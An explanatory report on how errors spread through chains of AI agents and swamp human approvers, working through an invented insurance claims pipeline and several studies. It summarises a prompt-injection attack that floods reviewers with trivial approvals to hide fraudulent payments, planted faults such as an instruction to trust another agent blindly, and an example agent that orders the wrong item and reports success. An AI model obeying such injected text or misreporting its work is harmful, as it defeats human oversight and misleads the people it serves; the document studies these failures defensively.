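# Cascading failures in AI agent pipelines and the overload of human reviewers

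## Agent pipelines and the people who check their output

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out a task in several steps with little human help. Organisations have begun to connect agents in an agent pipeline, where one agent's output becomes another's input. They often have a person approve the final result before it takes effect. The design suits claims handling, staff expenses and customer support.

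Pipelines can fail in ways that an agent working alone cannot. An early mistake can pass through the pipeline, with each later agent building on it. A fault can also make the agents send far more requests than usual. In both cases, the consequences reach the same human reviewer, who can examine only a limited number of cases an hour.

### Agents, handoffs and orchestrators

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model is the language model itself. The harness is the software that runs it in a loop: the model plans a next step, the harness turns that plan into an action such as a database query, the outcome goes back to the model, and the model plans again. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory and other services. On this definition the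 loop is essential. A program that sends one prompt to a model and files the answer is not an agent. (Words like "plan" describe output here. The model produces text that would count as planning if a person had written it.)

The loop lets an agent try another route when the first one fails, which older automation could not do because it followed a fixed sequence of steps. According to Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, this flexibility often makes the system less predictable. Language models fabricate answers, react to small changes in the wording of a request and frequently report inaccurate levels of confidence. Inaccurate confidence matters most in a pipeline, because an agent may get no sign that the output it receives is weak.

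A handoff occurs when one agent passes an output or a task to the next. Handoffs can arise even when nobody designed a pipeline. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe business units that each automate their own work and then find that the work overlaps. For example, after the personnel department's agent processes a new hire, an IT agent has to set up accounts and a finance agent has to set up pay. A single department can need handoffs too. A customer service team might use separate agents to sort enquiries, troubleshoot technical problems and handle cases that need escalation, and all of them need to know what the customer has already said.

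An orchestrator is an agent or an ordinary program that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), includes an example from software operations. One agent plans the release of new software, another monitors how it performs, a third reverses the release if it goes badly, and a coordinating agent assigns the work.

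### Chain, star and mesh

In a chain, the simplest arrangement, each agent passes its output to the next along a single route. In a star, the other agents exchange work only with a central orchestrator. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, describes the orchestrator in *Agentic Security* (2026) as a central agent that manages how tasks are distributed and executed. In a mesh, any agent can send work to any other. A marketplace where agents buy and sell is close to a mesh.

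A chain or star of *n* agents has *n* − 1 links, while a full mesh has *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Four agents have three links in a chain or star and six in a full mesh. With ten agents, the numbers are nine and 45.

The pipeline's shape also determines where an error can spread. In a chain, an error can reach only the agents that come after it. In a star, an outer agent's mistake has to pass through the hub to reach the others, so the hub is a natural place for a check. The hub's own mistakes can reach all the outer agents at once, and because every message passes through it, the hub is also the first place to look for congestion. In a mesh, a neighbour can also repeat an agent's error back to it, which looks like independent confirmation. Reid and colleagues call the tendency of agents to reinforce one another's mistakes conformity bias.

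Real systems mix these shapes, and one step of a chain may itself be a small star. Some experimental evidence gives reason to worry about the plain chain in particular. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises MAS-FIRE, a method that deliberately injects faults into multi-agent systems and measures how well they tolerate them. Linear pipelines were extremely vulnerable, while designs that go back over their work held up much better.

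### A claims pipeline to calculate with

Reid and colleagues give an internal claims-processing pipeline as their example of a system in which one organisation controls every agent and can therefore change or stop any of them. The pipeline below is of that type, but it and its figures are invented.

A home insurer runs four agents in a chain:

1. The intake agent reads the claim form and its attachments and fills in a record with the policy number, the date of the loss, the damage and the sum claimed.
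2. The triage agent compares the record with the policy and sorts the claim by type and cover.
3. The assessment agent works out what the insurer owes.
4. The drafting agent writes the letter to the customer and prepares any payment.

One employee, the approver, then reads the letter, can consult the file, and approves, rejects or corrects the case. Nothing leaves the company before that. A step like this, where work cannot continue until a person has decided, is a human checkpoint.

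The pipeline sends the approver an average of 9 cases an hour, and the approver can examine 12 an hour, at five minutes each. The approver's utilisation is the ratio of these two rates, 9/12 or 75 per cent, which leaves an average of 15 minutes free every hour. Because cases arrive at uneven intervals, a queue can still form well before the average reaches 12 an hour.

### Wrong content and excess requests

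Suppose a customer's pipe bursts on 3 May and she writes the date on the form as 03/05. The intake agent records it as 5 March. Her policy began on 1 April, so the triage agent marks the loss as outside the period of cover. The assessment agent sets the amount owed to zero, and the drafting agent writes a polite refusal that cites the correct clause of the policy. The refusal is wrong, even though the last three agents correctly processed the data they received.

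This is an error cascade, in which one wrong output spreads as later agents accept it and build on it. The cascade didn't add to the approver's workload, because the case was one of the usual nine.

A different fault occurs when the software around the intake agent loses its record of which claims it has already sent on, and every claim goes through twice. Each record is accurate and each letter is right, but the approver now receives 18 cases an hour and can examine only 12. A request burst is a sudden rise in the calls, tasks or approval requests that agents send, and it can do damage even if every request is correct.

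The two faults call for different remedies. Comparing the record with the original form would catch the wrong date but not the duplicates, while an hourly limit on the intake agent's submissions would hold back the duplicates without catching the wrong date. MAS-FIRE's list of fault types, as Meiklejohn reproduces it, includes both kinds. Hallucination (a model's confident fabrication) and blind trust concern what a message contains, while message cycle and message storm concern the number of messages.

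One fault can also set off the other. Sotiropoulos describes a constructed scenario in which a detection agent in a network defence system mistakes harmless traffic for the start of a coordinated attack. Downstream defence agents treat the alert as authoritative and escalate it through automated procedures that shut down services and isolate parts of the network, so the organisation causes its own outage. This requires no unusual malfunction, because each defence agent responds to the alert as its designers intended.

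An error starts a cascade when later work builds on it. If the triage agent had looked at the claim form and corrected the date, the mistake would have been isolated. Even a large error can be isolated. A drafting agent that adds a zero to a payment has made an expensive mistake, but no further agent builds on it, and the approver sees one wrong figure beside a correct assessment. Several agents can also make the same error without a cascade. If all four run on the same model, they may independently misread the same document in the same way. Reid and colleagues treat this separately, as monoculture collapse. The distinction matters in practice because blocking the handoff stops a cascade but does not help agents that share a blind spot.

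Testing agents one at a time therefore gives little information about the pipeline. The triage, assessment and drafting agents in the burst-pipe case would each have passed a test of their own step.

### Where people stand

Programmers can often check an agent's work by running it. Reid and colleagues contrast this with fields such as law, where a qualified person has to read and judge the output. Insurance claims are closer to law, which is one reason to keep a human approver. The approver's position in the pipeline determines how much work reaches them and which mistakes they have a chance of seeing.

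An organisation can ask people to approve individual actions. The harness pauses before the agent does something consequential and waits for permission. OWASP recommends explicit approval when an agent uses tools for financial, medical or administrative functions, and a human check before AI-written code runs with elevated privileges. The number of requests grows with the number of actions, and one task may contain many. If the insurer required a person to approve every agent's output, its 9 claims an hour would produce 36 decisions an hour. Each decision would be smaller, and the first would show the reviewer the date 5 March next to the form where the customer had written 03/05.

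The approver in the claims example instead reviews finished work, like the doctor who receives a diagnosis tool's recommendation and makes the final decision. This takes one review per case, but the evidence of an early mistake lies several steps back. The refusal letter is consistent with the assessment, and the assessment is consistent with the triage result, so the approver can see the mistake only by comparing them with the original form.

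A third possibility is to let the pipeline complete routine cases and send people the exceptions. OWASP favours a version of this, in which software decides low-risk cases and people review high-risk anomalies first. If the triage agent escalated one claim in three, the approver would see 3 an hour and could spend 20 minutes on each. This is by far the lightest load of the three, but it depends on the pipeline flagging the doubtful cases. It would probably not flag the burst-pipe claim, because a loss dated before the policy began is a clear-cut refusal.

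Many organisations will combine these positions. For example, a person might approve every payment above a set amount and see the rest only when they are escalated. The choice matters most under strain. When requests surge, the workload of someone who approves individual actions grows almost in proportion, while someone who handles exceptions gets more work only if the extra cases look exceptional.

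### OWASP's names for these risks

Security specialists have named most of these problems in two OWASP lists. The threat guide, the first in OWASP's series on agents, numbers its threats T1 to T17. Its current version, 1.1, dates from December 2025. OWASP (2025) published the shorter *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 specialists.

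| Label | OWASP's name | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault or malicious event spreads across connected agents and does more harm as it goes |
| T4 | Resource Overload | Attackers exhaust an AI system's computing power, memory or outside services |
| T5 | Cascading Hallucination Attacks | Plausible but false information spreads through connected systems and distorts decisions |
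| T10 | Overwhelming Human in the Loop | Attackers swamp the people who oversee agents, who then approve in haste |

The description of ASI08 follows a January 2026 slide by Sotiropoulos that was still marked "Release Candidate". ASI08 is the broadest of the four because it includes ordinary faults as well as attacks. Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a training course from a security company, counts a fault as an ASI08 case if it spreads, whether it began as a hallucinated decision, a malicious prompt or a corrupted response from a tool. SC Media reports that the symptoms OWASP lists include rapid propagation and spread from one customer's part of a shared system into another's.

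The three older entries assume an attacker, which is too narrow because the mechanisms they describe can also operate without one. The insurer's pipeline, for example, needed no intruder to send out duplicates. OWASP's own example of cascading hallucination is an agent that misreads a suspicious transaction as legitimate, after which other agents validate the reading and act on it. Under Resource Overload, OWASP notes that agents can start tasks on their own, create further processes and draw in other agents, so that consumption grows exponentially. The entry on overwhelmed reviewers attributes the weakness to systems in which human capacity "cannot keep up with multi-agent operations".

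An attacker can make this overload much more harmful by hiding chosen requests among the many that reviewers must check. OWASP's example for T10 is an expense system similar to the claims pipeline. The attacker plants instructions in a submitted document (a prompt injection) that make the agent escalate thousands of trivial approval requests. The reviewers start approving everything without checking it and let through a few large fraudulent payments.

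Human overload has no entry of its own in the Top 10. The closest is ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, which is about people who trust an agent too readily, but a reviewer can run out of time to check an agent's output without trusting it. The lists are also expert judgement. They show that specialists take these failures seriously, but they don't measure how often a pipeline cascades or how many reviewers have more work than they can handle.

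To guard against cascading hallucinations, OWASP recommends validating AI-generated information a second time before anyone uses it in a critical decision, but it acknowledges that this runs into the same limits of scale as human oversight. The insurer could require the approver to confirm every date of loss against the original form, which would have caught the burst-pipe error. But this would add nine checks an hour, and at 100 seconds each, they would take up all 15 minutes the approver has to spare.

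## How one wrong output spreads from agent to agent

The number of faulty letters that reach the insurer's approver depends on how often each agent makes a mistake and how often a later agent corrects it. Suppose that each of the four agents errs in 5 per cent of cases, that the errors are independent, and that none are corrected. A letter is then right only if all four steps were right, which happens in 0.95⁴, or 81.5 per cent, of cases. The other 18.5 per cent are faulty, which at 9 cases an hour is about 13 letters in an eight-hour day.

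Now let each later agent repair a fifth of the faulty cases it inherits, while still spoiling 5 per cent of the sound ones. If *p* is the share of faulty cases after one agent, the share after the next is

0.8*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

With repair, the share of faulty cases rises from 5 per cent to 8.75, then 11.6, then 13.7 per cent, or about 10 faulty letters a day. Repair helps more in longer chains. Without it, ten agents leave 40 per cent of cases faulty, and the share keeps climbing towards 100 per cent as the chain gets longer. Repair makes the share level off at 20 per cent, where agents repair as many cases as they spoil.

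Assuming that the agents err independently could make the estimated share of faulty letters too high or too low. If the agents share a blind spot, their errors overlap, and in the extreme case only 5 per cent of letters are faulty. But an agent that would have made the same mistake itself is unlikely to repair it. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed repair rate of a fifth.

### Adoption, transmission and recovery

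*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of an error much as epidemiologists model the spread of a disease. It follows a single false statement through a group of agents. An agent counts as adopting the statement if its output asserts or depends on it, but not if the output mentions it only to reject it. In the burst-pipe claim, the triage agent adopts the wrong date when it marks the loss as outside the period of cover, even if it never repeats the date.

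The model needs four quantities:

- *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the statement at round *t*. The average over all agents is the coverage.
- β is the transmission probability, the chance that an agent holding the statement passes it to a given reader of its output in one round.
- δ is the recovery rate, the chance that an agent holding the statement drops it in one round, whether by forgetting, self-correction or an outside check.
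- *A* is the network, a table of which agents read whose output.

The update rule gives the probability for the next round:

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The product runs over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The term before the plus sign covers the case where agent *i* already held the statement and keeps it. The term after it covers the case where agent *i* did not hold the statement but adopts it from at least one source. If β is 0.5 and every source certainly holds the statement, the chance of adoption is 50 per cent with one source, 75 per cent with two and 87.5 per cent with three. The rule counts each source separately, even if all three copied the statement from the same place.

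Xie and colleagues work out when a small error grows by simplifying the rule for the early stage, when hardly any agents have adopted the statement. Each round then multiplies the error by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(*A*), so the error grows if βρ(*A*) is greater than δ.

The new term, ρ(*A*), is the spectral radius of the network (the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of *A*). It is the factor by which the number of routes a message can take grows with each additional step, in the long run. In a full mesh of five agents, each agent passes its output to four others, so the number of routes quadruples at every step and ρ(*A*) is 4. In a star of five where messages go both ways, the hub reaches four agents but each of them can reply only to the hub. The number of routes quadruples every two steps, so ρ(*A*) is 2. The condition therefore compares how fast agents pass an error around with how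 fast they drop it.

### Why the condition fails for a plain chain

A strictly one-way chain has a ρ(*A*) of zero. In a chain of five agents, no agent reads the last one's output, so no route is longer than four steps and the count of routes falls to zero beyond that length. βρ(*A*) is then also zero and can never exceed δ. Staying below this threshold does not show that a pipeline is safe, because the insurer's pipeline stays below it despite the burst-pipe error.

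Xie and colleagues' own measurements contradict that reading. To calibrate the model, they ran groups of five agents for five rounds, 20 times for each arrangement, and recorded how far a planted codeword spread. According to the wiring in the appendix, each agent in the chain sends its output only to the next agent. The wiring determines ρ(*A*), while β and δ were fitted to the results.

| Arrangement of five agents | ρ(*A*) | β | δ | βρ(*A*) | Final coverage |
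|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Full mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

The chain fails the condition for growth and still ends with 92 per cent coverage, because ρ(*A*) describes whether an error can keep renewing itself through loops. A chain has no loops, so the codeword would eventually die out if the agents ran for ever. But with a δ of 0.005, the first agent would need about 138 rounds to reach an even chance of having dropped it, and a pipeline finishes long before that. For a single pass down a chain, the probability that the error crosses every link is more useful. With a β of 0.92, a mistake by the intake agent would cross the three links to the drafting agent in 0.92³, or 78 per cent, of cases.

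Other results also fit the condition badly. Adding links to a network can never lower ρ(*A*), yet a version of the chain with occasional backward links ended with lower coverage (82 per cent) than the chain without them. When Xie and colleagues switched on a defence that screens messages between agents, βρ(*A*) still exceeded δ in all four cases they fitted, although final coverage was only 4 to 18 per cent. They describe the condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk, which seems right.

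The model's close fit to the calibration data is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each curve has two adjustable parameters and only four points to match. The codeword was a random tag with no meaning, so the agents had no reason to doubt it, and a recovery rate (δ) near zero is unsurprising. When δ is that low, almost any network with a loop satisfies the condition, whatever its shape. I would keep the model's vocabulary (transmission, recovery, exposure to several sources) but not use the condition to approve a design.

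### One planted error in six frameworks

For a more realistic test, Xie and colleagues used six open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They set up LangChain and MetaGPT as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes. Each team had three or four agents with roles such as architect, engineer and reviewer. The researchers added a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved to the standing instructions of the agent that starts the work, then counted how many agents came to rely on it.

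In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2 per cent had, with large differences between runs. The shape of the network mainly affected how fast the notice spread. In the chains, coverage rose as each agent took its turn. In LangGraph, the notice reached most of the team by the second step, once the hub had sent it out. In the meshes, it took no more than three steps.

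The LangChain team is another one-way chain, since later agents never send anything back. Each agent reads everything the earlier agents produced, so a late agent may see an early error several times and has several chances to accept it. The last agent is a reviewer, but Xie and colleagues conclude that adding a reviewer agent does not reliably stop an error that has started to spread. This is plausible when the reviewer reads only what the earlier agents wrote, because those documents all agree with one another.

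Where the error starts makes a large difference in a star. When Xie and colleagues planted it in the hub, infection (their word for adoption) reached 100 per cent in both star frameworks. When they planted it in one of the outer agents, infection reached 9.7 per cent in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI. If these are shares of a four-agent team, they are lower than the 25 per cent that a single infected agent would represent, so in many runs even the outer agent with the planted error did not pass it on. (In LangGraph, an outer agent works only when the hub calls on it.)

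The update rule does not predict this gap, because it uses one value of β for every link. Under that rule, an outer agent's error should reach the hub a little later and then spread to everyone. A more likely explanation is that agents give more weight to a hub's messages because they receive them as assignments, whereas the hub receives their messages as results it may not use. An hour spent checking an orchestrator's outgoing messages therefore probably prevents more damage than an hour spent checking one of its workers.

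Xie and colleagues also argue that correcting an error takes more work the later it happens. They corrected the error at different points and counted the "polluted rounds" that had built up by then: 1.0 at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This count measures how much faulty material existed before the correction, not how much work the correction took or whether it succeeded, and it can hardly fall as time passes. Their claim still holds for the insurer, though. If the triage agent notices the wrong date, someone has to change one field, but if the approver notices it, the triage result, the assessment and the letter all have to be redone.

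### What planted errors can show

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that researchers plant errors because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system, and because planting them makes the conditions repeatable. These experiments can show how far a particular error spreads from a particular place, but not how often agents make such errors themselves.

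Where the notice appears matters a great deal, because a model is supposed to obey its standing instructions. An agent that adopts a notice found there is arguably doing its job. In attack experiments, Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message. In most settings it infected the final product in almost none of the runs, and the highest rate was 46.7 per cent, for MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics. Claims that they disguised as legitimate spread far more widely, but nobody deliberately disguises an accidental error in this way.

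The 100 per cent figures are therefore best read as what happens once the first agent is fully committed to an error that no other agent can recognise. Some accidental errors are like this, such as the wrong date of 5 March, which looks like any other date and which the triage agent has no form to check against. Triage would probably catch an obviously absurd claim about what a policy covers.

### Failures that nobody planted

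Observational studies examine failed runs to find out what went wrong. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 annotated traces, or logs of complete runs, from seven frameworks. They first analysed 150 traces with expert annotators and derived a taxonomy, MAST, of 14 kinds of failure in three categories: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the result. The annotators' agreement was high, at κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then used a language model to label the larger collection.

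MAST is useful for studying cascades because it separates faults that look alike from outside, though it counts kinds of failure and so can't give a transmission rate. Meiklejohn's example is an agent "stuck in a loop", which may be repeating a step or may have lost the conversation history. Each fault needs a different repair. He also argues that failures between agents are the hardest to fix. Rewriting a role description often helps with a design fault, but it does little when one agent fails to work out what information another needs. In the insurer's pipeline, the intake agent passes on a date without noting that the original was ambiguous, because nothing in its task suggests that the triage agent needs that information.

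The traces come from coding, mathematics and general agent tasks with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are several generations old. The categories will probably apply to newer models better than any frequencies from these traces would.

### How often later agents repair a mistake

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) comes closest to measuring the repair rate that had to be assumed in the claims arithmetic. In the study's pipeline, a planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answers the question after seeing the proposal, and a critic can revise the result. Because each question has a known answer, Barrak could record at every step whether an agent had repaired a wrong answer or made a right one wrong. Barrak tested eight combinations of three models on 673 questions about programming, logic and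 school-examination subjects.

The planner's error rate ranged from 0.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro on programming to 40.5 per cent for GPT-4o on examination questions. Barrak reports repair rates between 1.3 and 10.0 per cent for the later agents and harm rates between 0.25 and 1.9 per cent, but does not state what these are percentages of. A 10 per cent repair rate could mean that the later agents fixed most of the planner's errors if it is a percentage of all cases, but would mean that they left 90 per cent of the errors in place if it is a percentage of the errors.

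Using the study's accuracy figures avoids this problem. For pipelines with GPT-4o as the planner, the table below compares the share of wrong answers after the planning step with the share at the end of the pipeline.

| Questions | Wrong after the GPT-4o planner | Wrong at the end, GPT-4o in all three roles | Wrong at the end, Claude Sonnet 4 as executor and Gemini 2.5 Pro as critic | Wrong when Gemini 2.5 Pro worked alone |
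|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Logic | 28.6% | 28.6% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Examination subjects | 40.5% | 22.8% | 9.1% | 7.6% |

When GPT-4o filled all three roles, the two later steps did not reduce the number of errors on the programming and logic questions. They removed nearly half of the errors on the examination questions, so a model can sometimes correct itself. Different and mostly stronger models removed between a third and nine tenths of the planner's errors. But those models could also see the question, and Gemini working alone did as well as the whole pipeline or better, so they may have been answering afresh more than correcting the planner's answer. On the logic questions, the pipeline scored four points lower than Gemini alone, possibly because the later models started from the planner's wrong answers.

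Barrak also concludes that a flawed first step causes most of the failures that the pipeline never recovers from. This deserves some caution because the scoring rule favors that result. The rule attributes the failure to the planner whenever all three agents are wrong, even on questions so hard that each would have failed alone. Failures on those questions reflect a weakness the agents share rather than an error that spread from the planner.

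The experiment doesn't show that structured handoffs, in which each agent's output is checked and passed on in a consistent format, prevent cascades. In the most striking case, accuracy on programming questions rose from 61.4 to 97.6 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4 filled all three roles. However, Claude as planner in the structured pipelines was already right 96.1 per cent of the time, before any handoff. Nearly all of the gain must therefore have come from how the first agent was asked or how its answer was recorded. The structured version was more accurate in 17 of the 24 comparisons, less accurate in five and equal in two, and it typically cost two to three times as much as a single model. Recording each step is still useful for finding where an error began.

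### Evidence that errors can shrink along a chain

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea that errors grow as they pass from agent to agent. In 500 runs, chains of two or three agents wrote about ten subjects, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The researchers planted no errors. They split each text into individual claims and gave it a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where a lower score means fewer unsupported claims. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last.

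Following individual claims from one agent to the next gives a more detailed picture:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Hallucination preserved | 21.3% |
| Hallucination weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Hallucination amplified | 7.3% |
| Sound claim spoiled by overcorrection | 3.8% |
| Changed in meaning | 1.6% |

Amplification occurred but was uncommon. If the insurer's later agents corrected 35 per cent of the errors passed to them instead of 20 per cent, the share of faulty letters would fall from 13.7 to 10.9 per cent.

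The score improved partly because agents deleted some unsupported claims, which made the text safer but left it with less content. Factual accuracy also fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the same three steps.

The order of the models is also a problem. The reported averages imply that GPT-5.3 always started the main chains and that LLaMA-3-70B always finished the three-agent ones, because LLaMA's average over the whole study is identical to the third agent's score. The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 therefore reflects both the effect of passing work along and the difference between the two models. A separate test used other orders. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with an average of 0.418 when it came first. The same model scored about 0.08 to 0.09 better when it had two earlier drafts to work from, which suggests a real benefit, though one much smaller than the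 headline figure of 0.15.

Errors shrink in the experiments of Jamshidi and colleagues but take over whole teams in those of Xie and colleagues. I think most of the difference lies in what the later agents could know. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original question along with all the earlier answers, and the questions covered subjects that are common in language models' training data. A model that reads a wrong statement about photosynthesis can compare it with what it learned in training. The agents that read the outdated notice about a data source had no grounds for doubting it.

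On this view, the repair rate in the insurer's pipeline depends on the kind of error. If the assessment agent adds up the repair costs incorrectly, the drafting agent may well notice, because it can redo the arithmetic from the figures in the file. The repair rate for a misread date of loss is close to zero, because an agent can't work out the correct date from general knowledge.

### When sending work back helps

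In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) provide experimental evidence that linear pipelines tolerate faults badly. They planted 15 types of fault in systems with three architectures by altering an agent's prompt, rewriting its responses or interfering with the delivery of messages. To create blind trust, for instance, they added an instruction to accept everything from a named agent as absolutely true.

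In one illustration of how agents might recover from an injected fault, a user asks for a silk scarf, but the fault changes the order to wool socks, which the shop doesn't have. In the good outcome, the agents go back to the user's request, see that it never mentioned socks, and order the silk scarf. In the bad one, an agent tries to fix the immediate problem, orders a wool scarf, and reports success. The agents react to the error message in both cases, but they get the order right only when they return to the original request.

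Jia and colleagues found that iterative designs, in which agents send work back for another attempt, neutralised over 40 per cent of the faults that caused linear workflows to collapse, though the rest could still do damage. Stronger models reasoned better about content but were more vulnerable to corrupted prompts, because they followed instructions more strictly. This is consistent with the near-total adoption of the false notice in the six-framework experiment, where the notice was among an agent's instructions.

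*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* describes experiments that planted mistakes in agents' responses across six systems and four tasks. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent in a hierarchy where one agent directs two others that exchange work with each other, and by 10.5 and 23.7 per cent in two other structures. The hierarchy may have done better because of the exchange between the two workers, the position of the agent in charge, or both. With an added agent to inspect messages and a way for agents to challenge one another, the systems recovered from up to 96.4 per cent of the errors.

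These findings are consistent with the condition that βρ(*A*) must exceed δ for an error to spread, because a loop can affect both sides of it. Adding a loop raises ρ(*A*) or leaves it unchanged, and a higher ρ(*A*) makes the condition easier to meet. When agents in a mesh repeat an unverified claim to one another, each repetition gives the error another chance to spread. But if an agent uses the loop to return work that fails a test, the loop also raises the recovery rate δ. The same connection can serve both uses, so a diagram of who sends messages to whom doesn't show how a loop is being used.

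For the insurer, a useful loop would let the triage agent return any claim whose date of loss falls before the policy began. The intake agent would then have to reread the form and consider whether 03/05 might mean 3 May. If it only looked up its own record, it would send back 5 March again, and the triage agent could take the repeated date as confirmation.

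## Why errors become harder to detect as they travel

An error becomes harder to trace each time an agent uses it to produce something new. In the burst-pipe claim, the approver could catch the wrong date by looking at the form. To catch the same error in the finished letter, the approver first has to work out which date the letter depends on and where that date came from.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, illustrates the process with an error in an analysis of Boeing's accounts. A researcher agent gives the cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true value is $63.1 billion. An analyst agent then calculates that costs rose by 8.3 per cent, and a writer agent attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. A reviewer agent, which cannot see the source documents, judges the text well reasoned and approves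 it.

Each step removes something a checker could have used. Anyone can compare the first figure with one line of a company filing. The growth rate may not appear in any filing, so a checker needs the costs for both years and the formula. In the example, the previous year's cost was about $65.7 billion, and the correct figure would have shown a fall of 4 per cent. The writer agent has therefore explained a rise that never happened, and a reader who finds the explanation plausible has another reason to believe it did. The approval then suggests that someone checked the facts, although the reviewer could only check whether the text was internally consistent.

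Handoffs between agents lose the doubt about an answer as well as its source. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent that wavers between answers may hand over only the one it chose, so the next agent sees no sign of doubt and may trust the answer too much. The paper measures how well different handoffs preserve the original uncertainty, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Answers with a numerical uncertainty score reached 0.67 to 0.77, and answers with a written description of the uncertainty reached about 0.79. Passing on the model's internal state worked best, at 0.87 to 0.89. For the insurer, a note that the date "could also be 3 May" would probably be more useful than a confidence score, because it also gives the triage agent a specific date to check.

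### Planting 346 wrong figures

To measure the loss, Singh and Pawar built the four-agent pipeline on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it 140 questions about company filings, each with a known numerical answer. After the researcher agent finished, a program altered two or three of its figures per question, 346 in all, shifting amounts by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Each later agent saw only the text from the agent before it.

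Singh and Pawar then checked every agent's output for the errors. GPT-4o, told to act as a financial auditor but given no sources, flagged suspicious claims, and a simple matching program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Output examined | Found by GPT-4o without sources | Found by the program with the correct figures | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher: raw figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
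| Analyst: calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer: narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer: approved text | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline came at the first two handoffs, where figures became calculations and calculations became prose. Both methods missed the same 82 of the 346 errors (23.7 per cent) in the approved text.

Some of those 82 may no longer have been present. In a later run on a different model, with no checks, the share of planted values still present fell from 96.8 per cent to 60.7 per cent by the end, so agents evidently drop or replace some figures as they rewrite. The report can still be wrong after a wrong figure is gone, because a growth rate calculated from that figure can remain.

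Stronger models help, but they still miss errors. Singh and Pawar asked four other models to find the errors in the raw figures, again without sources, and the models found between 51.4 and 87.0 per cent of them. They found 71 to 98 per cent of the wrong percentages but only 49 to 86 per cent of the wrong dollar amounts. A large company's costs can be overstated by 13 per cent without looking suspicious, because the higher amount is also plausible.

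### Checks at the handoffs

Singh and Pawar next ran the matching program at each of the three handoffs, marking wrong figures and passing corrections to the next agent. The share of errors that reached the final report fell from 60.7 to 16.2 per cent, and the share of reports free of planted errors rose from 18.6 to 68.6 per cent. When the program ran only after the last agent, 58.4 per cent of errors remained. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

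That conclusion goes too far, because the final check could flag errors in the finished report but could not send it back for correction. Errors were therefore bound to survive at close to the same rate as with no check. In the first experiment, the program still found 67.1 per cent of the errors in the approved text, so a final check that could send the report back might have removed many of them, though an early check would have had more errors to find.

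The checks at the handoffs also had access to the correct figures, so an insurer would get the same benefit only from a check that reads the customer's form. Even then, the repair can fail. In 87 of the 266 cases where the program caught an error, the next agent left out the wrong value but didn't add the right one.

### Does a Markov process fit the data?

Singh and Pawar describe an error as moving through four states: raw fact, derived, narrative and invisible. The escape probability at each boundary is the chance that the error gets past the check there. They put it at 24.6 per cent between raw fact and derived, 48.3 per cent between derived and narrative, and 89.3 per cent between narrative and invisible.

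They treat this as a first-order Markov process, in which the chance of the next step depends only on the current state and not on the path that led to it. The chance of getting past all three checks is then the product of the three probabilities:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6 per cent

If the three checks had been independent, at least one would have caught 89.4 per cent of the errors. Together they caught only 76.9 per cent, and the first check alone caught 75.4 per cent. The other two caught about five of the 85 errors that the first one missed, whereas a second check with an independent 51.7 per cent chance of success would have caught about 44. All three checks ran the same program, so if it failed to recognise a figure's format once, it probably failed again in later checks.

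The first experiment raises the same doubt. Two of the 250 errors that were detectable in both the analyst's and the writer's output had become undetectable in the approved text, compared with 11 of the 13 that were detectable in the writer's output but not the analyst's. In a first-order process, the two proportions should be similar. Thirteen is a small number, and some of those detections may have been lucky, but 244 of the 346 errors were detectable at every stage. The simplest explanation is that some errors stay detectable whatever the agents do with them, while others become undetectable early.

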